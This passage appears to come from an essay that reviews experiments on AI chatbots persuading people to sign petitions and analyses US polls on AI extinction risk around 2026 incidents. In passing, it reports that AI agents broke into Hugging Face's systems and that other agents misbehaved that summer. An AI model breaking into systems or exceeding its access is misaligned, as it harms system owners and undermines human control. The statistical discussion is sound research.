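The political experiments suggest that a chatbot could still shift people's estimates of AI risk, since chatbots shifted opinions on policy questions that have no settled answer. But it could presumably shift them in either direction. An experimenter could test this by having the same model argue to half of the participants that the risk is high and to the other half that it is low. If both versions moved people by similar amounts, the experiment would mostly measure the model's persuasiveness and provide very little evidence about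 AI risk.

### Changing an attitude and getting a signature

Most of these studies measured people's opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) also measured their actions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model about either a neutral topic or one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign a petition, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

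The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to donate to the organisation behind it. These are big effects for a conversation of about seven minutes, although the researchers paid people to take part.

The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Instructing the model to provide information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but made almost no difference to signing. In the second experiment, providing information was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points), and the best was a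 mixed strategy that let the model choose among all the others (23.7 points).

These figures are too weak to support a claim of "no correlation." With only 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.55. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. The correlation compares versions of a conversation, not people, so it doesn't mean that someone's opinion of a petition is unrelated to whether she signs it.

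The evidence is better that different people responded in different ways. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already had. People who already agree may need someone to ask them to act, since they don't need another argument.

This matters for AI risk because so many people say they are worried and do nothing about it. An advocate who wants signatures on a petition about AI might do better to approach those people with a definite request than to argue with sceptics. An advocate who wants to change beliefs should argue with the sceptics instead. Signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, so the petition experiments don't show how far this extends to larger commitments, such as changing jobs because of AI risk.

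Information about the action itself may still help. In the comparison with professional canvassers, the AI was told to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. It raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The experiment didn't test any other strategy, so something other than the explanation may have made the difference. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

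### Polls before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A speaker who is told "an AI would never do that" can now cite the break-in rather than rely on a forecast. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had predicted that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views at least a little. If the public reacts similarly, polls should show more concern after the incidents than before.

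At first sight, visible incidents do seem to have raised public concern about AI. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* discusses an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Public First survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In that survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought it almost certain. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

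The three polls asked different questions, so 53, 63 and 73 can't be read as a trend. A man who thought throughout that AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity would have said in 2025 that it was unlikely. He might well have chosen "moderate risk" in the Politico poll, and he could have told Quinnipiac that he was somewhat concerned. These answers would have moved him from the reassured group to the worried one, even though his estimate stayed the same.

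The share even fell, from 53% to 37%, if "likely" in 2025 corresponds to "almost certainly" or "significant risk" in 2026. High figures also predate the incidents by three years. In one 2023 poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*), and in another that year, 76% of voters said it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

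Answers to policy questions also depend on the options offered. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People who favour slowing down have to choose between pausing and continuing if a poll offers nothing in between. Polls in 2023 found 51% to 61% support for pausing some kinds of AI development, so there is no obvious sign that the incidents made a pause more popular.

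### The questions that pollsters repeated

Only a repeated question can show a change in opinion, and two are useful here. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs gives the result of the same question for late 2024, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports the results up to March.

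| Repeated question | Before the incidents | 2026, after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ending the human race, all adults concerned | 46% (2023), 36% (late 2024) | No comparable figure |
| The same, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| The same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| AI doing more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |

The Quinnipiac question has the best timing, because pollsters asked it a few months before the incidents and again shortly afterwards. Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before the attack and then stayed about the same. The earlier rise may have had more to do with work than with rogue AI, since the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same year (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But the Quinnipiac question is about everyday life, so someone who read about the attack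 and began to fear for humanity's future could still expect AI to be useful to her at work and give the same answer.

YouGov's question is about the right subject, but its timing is worse. Liberals became much more worried at some point between 2023 and 2026, possibly before the summer. The fall from 46% to 36% among all adults is also a reason not to read too much into two data points. It is too large to be sampling error, but in 2023 the question followed two others, which could have affected the answers.

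In a survey from around March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This isn't a reliable baseline for concern about AI. Although AI is a technology, more than 41% might have expressed concern if the question had named it, because naming AI probably reminds people of a danger that the word "technology" doesn't bring to mind.

The split between liberals and conservatives is the most surprising result. Coppock found that groups that disagree usually change their views in the same direction when they receive the same information, so if everyone had heard only about the attack, conservatives should have become more worried too. Perhaps they heard less about it. They may also have been following their leaders, since in September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence and President Trump rejected the idea. In the Politico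 poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk, though 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Large majorities still want safety standards for AI companies, but worry about extinction may be starting to divide by party.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, more respondents were concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). There is no earlier reading to show whether the 33% had grown.

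### How to find out what the incidents did

Pollsters missed their easiest opportunity by not asking the same people about human survival in June, August and late September. The August answers would have helped to separate the effect of the attack from that of the September warnings, but the Politico and Quinnipiac polls came after both.

Some surveys that included a question or two about AI may have been running when the news broke. People who answered the day before should be much like those who answered the day after, except that the second group could have heard the news. A sudden difference between their answers would be good evidence that the news caused it. Repeating Politico's question would also help, because it has already been asked in six countries. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate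 risk. If another incident gets heavy coverage in some of those countries and little in others, researchers could compare how much opinion changes in each.

If many people haven't heard of the Hugging Face attack, like most of those in Engagious's August focus groups, researchers could still run an experiment on its effect. They could randomly assign people to read a plain account of the attack, a warning from someone who had left an AI company, both, or an article about something else. They would then ask participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they think of a particular law, offer them a real petition to sign, and contact everyone again several months later. If the account of the attack persuaded people more than the warning did, that would support the idea that people respond more to facts than to testimony.

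Researchers should also ask people why they answered as they did. One reader may become more worried after concluding from the attack that AI companies can't control their own systems, while another may become less worried because people found the agents and stopped them. These changes could cancel out, so that the average answer shows no effect.
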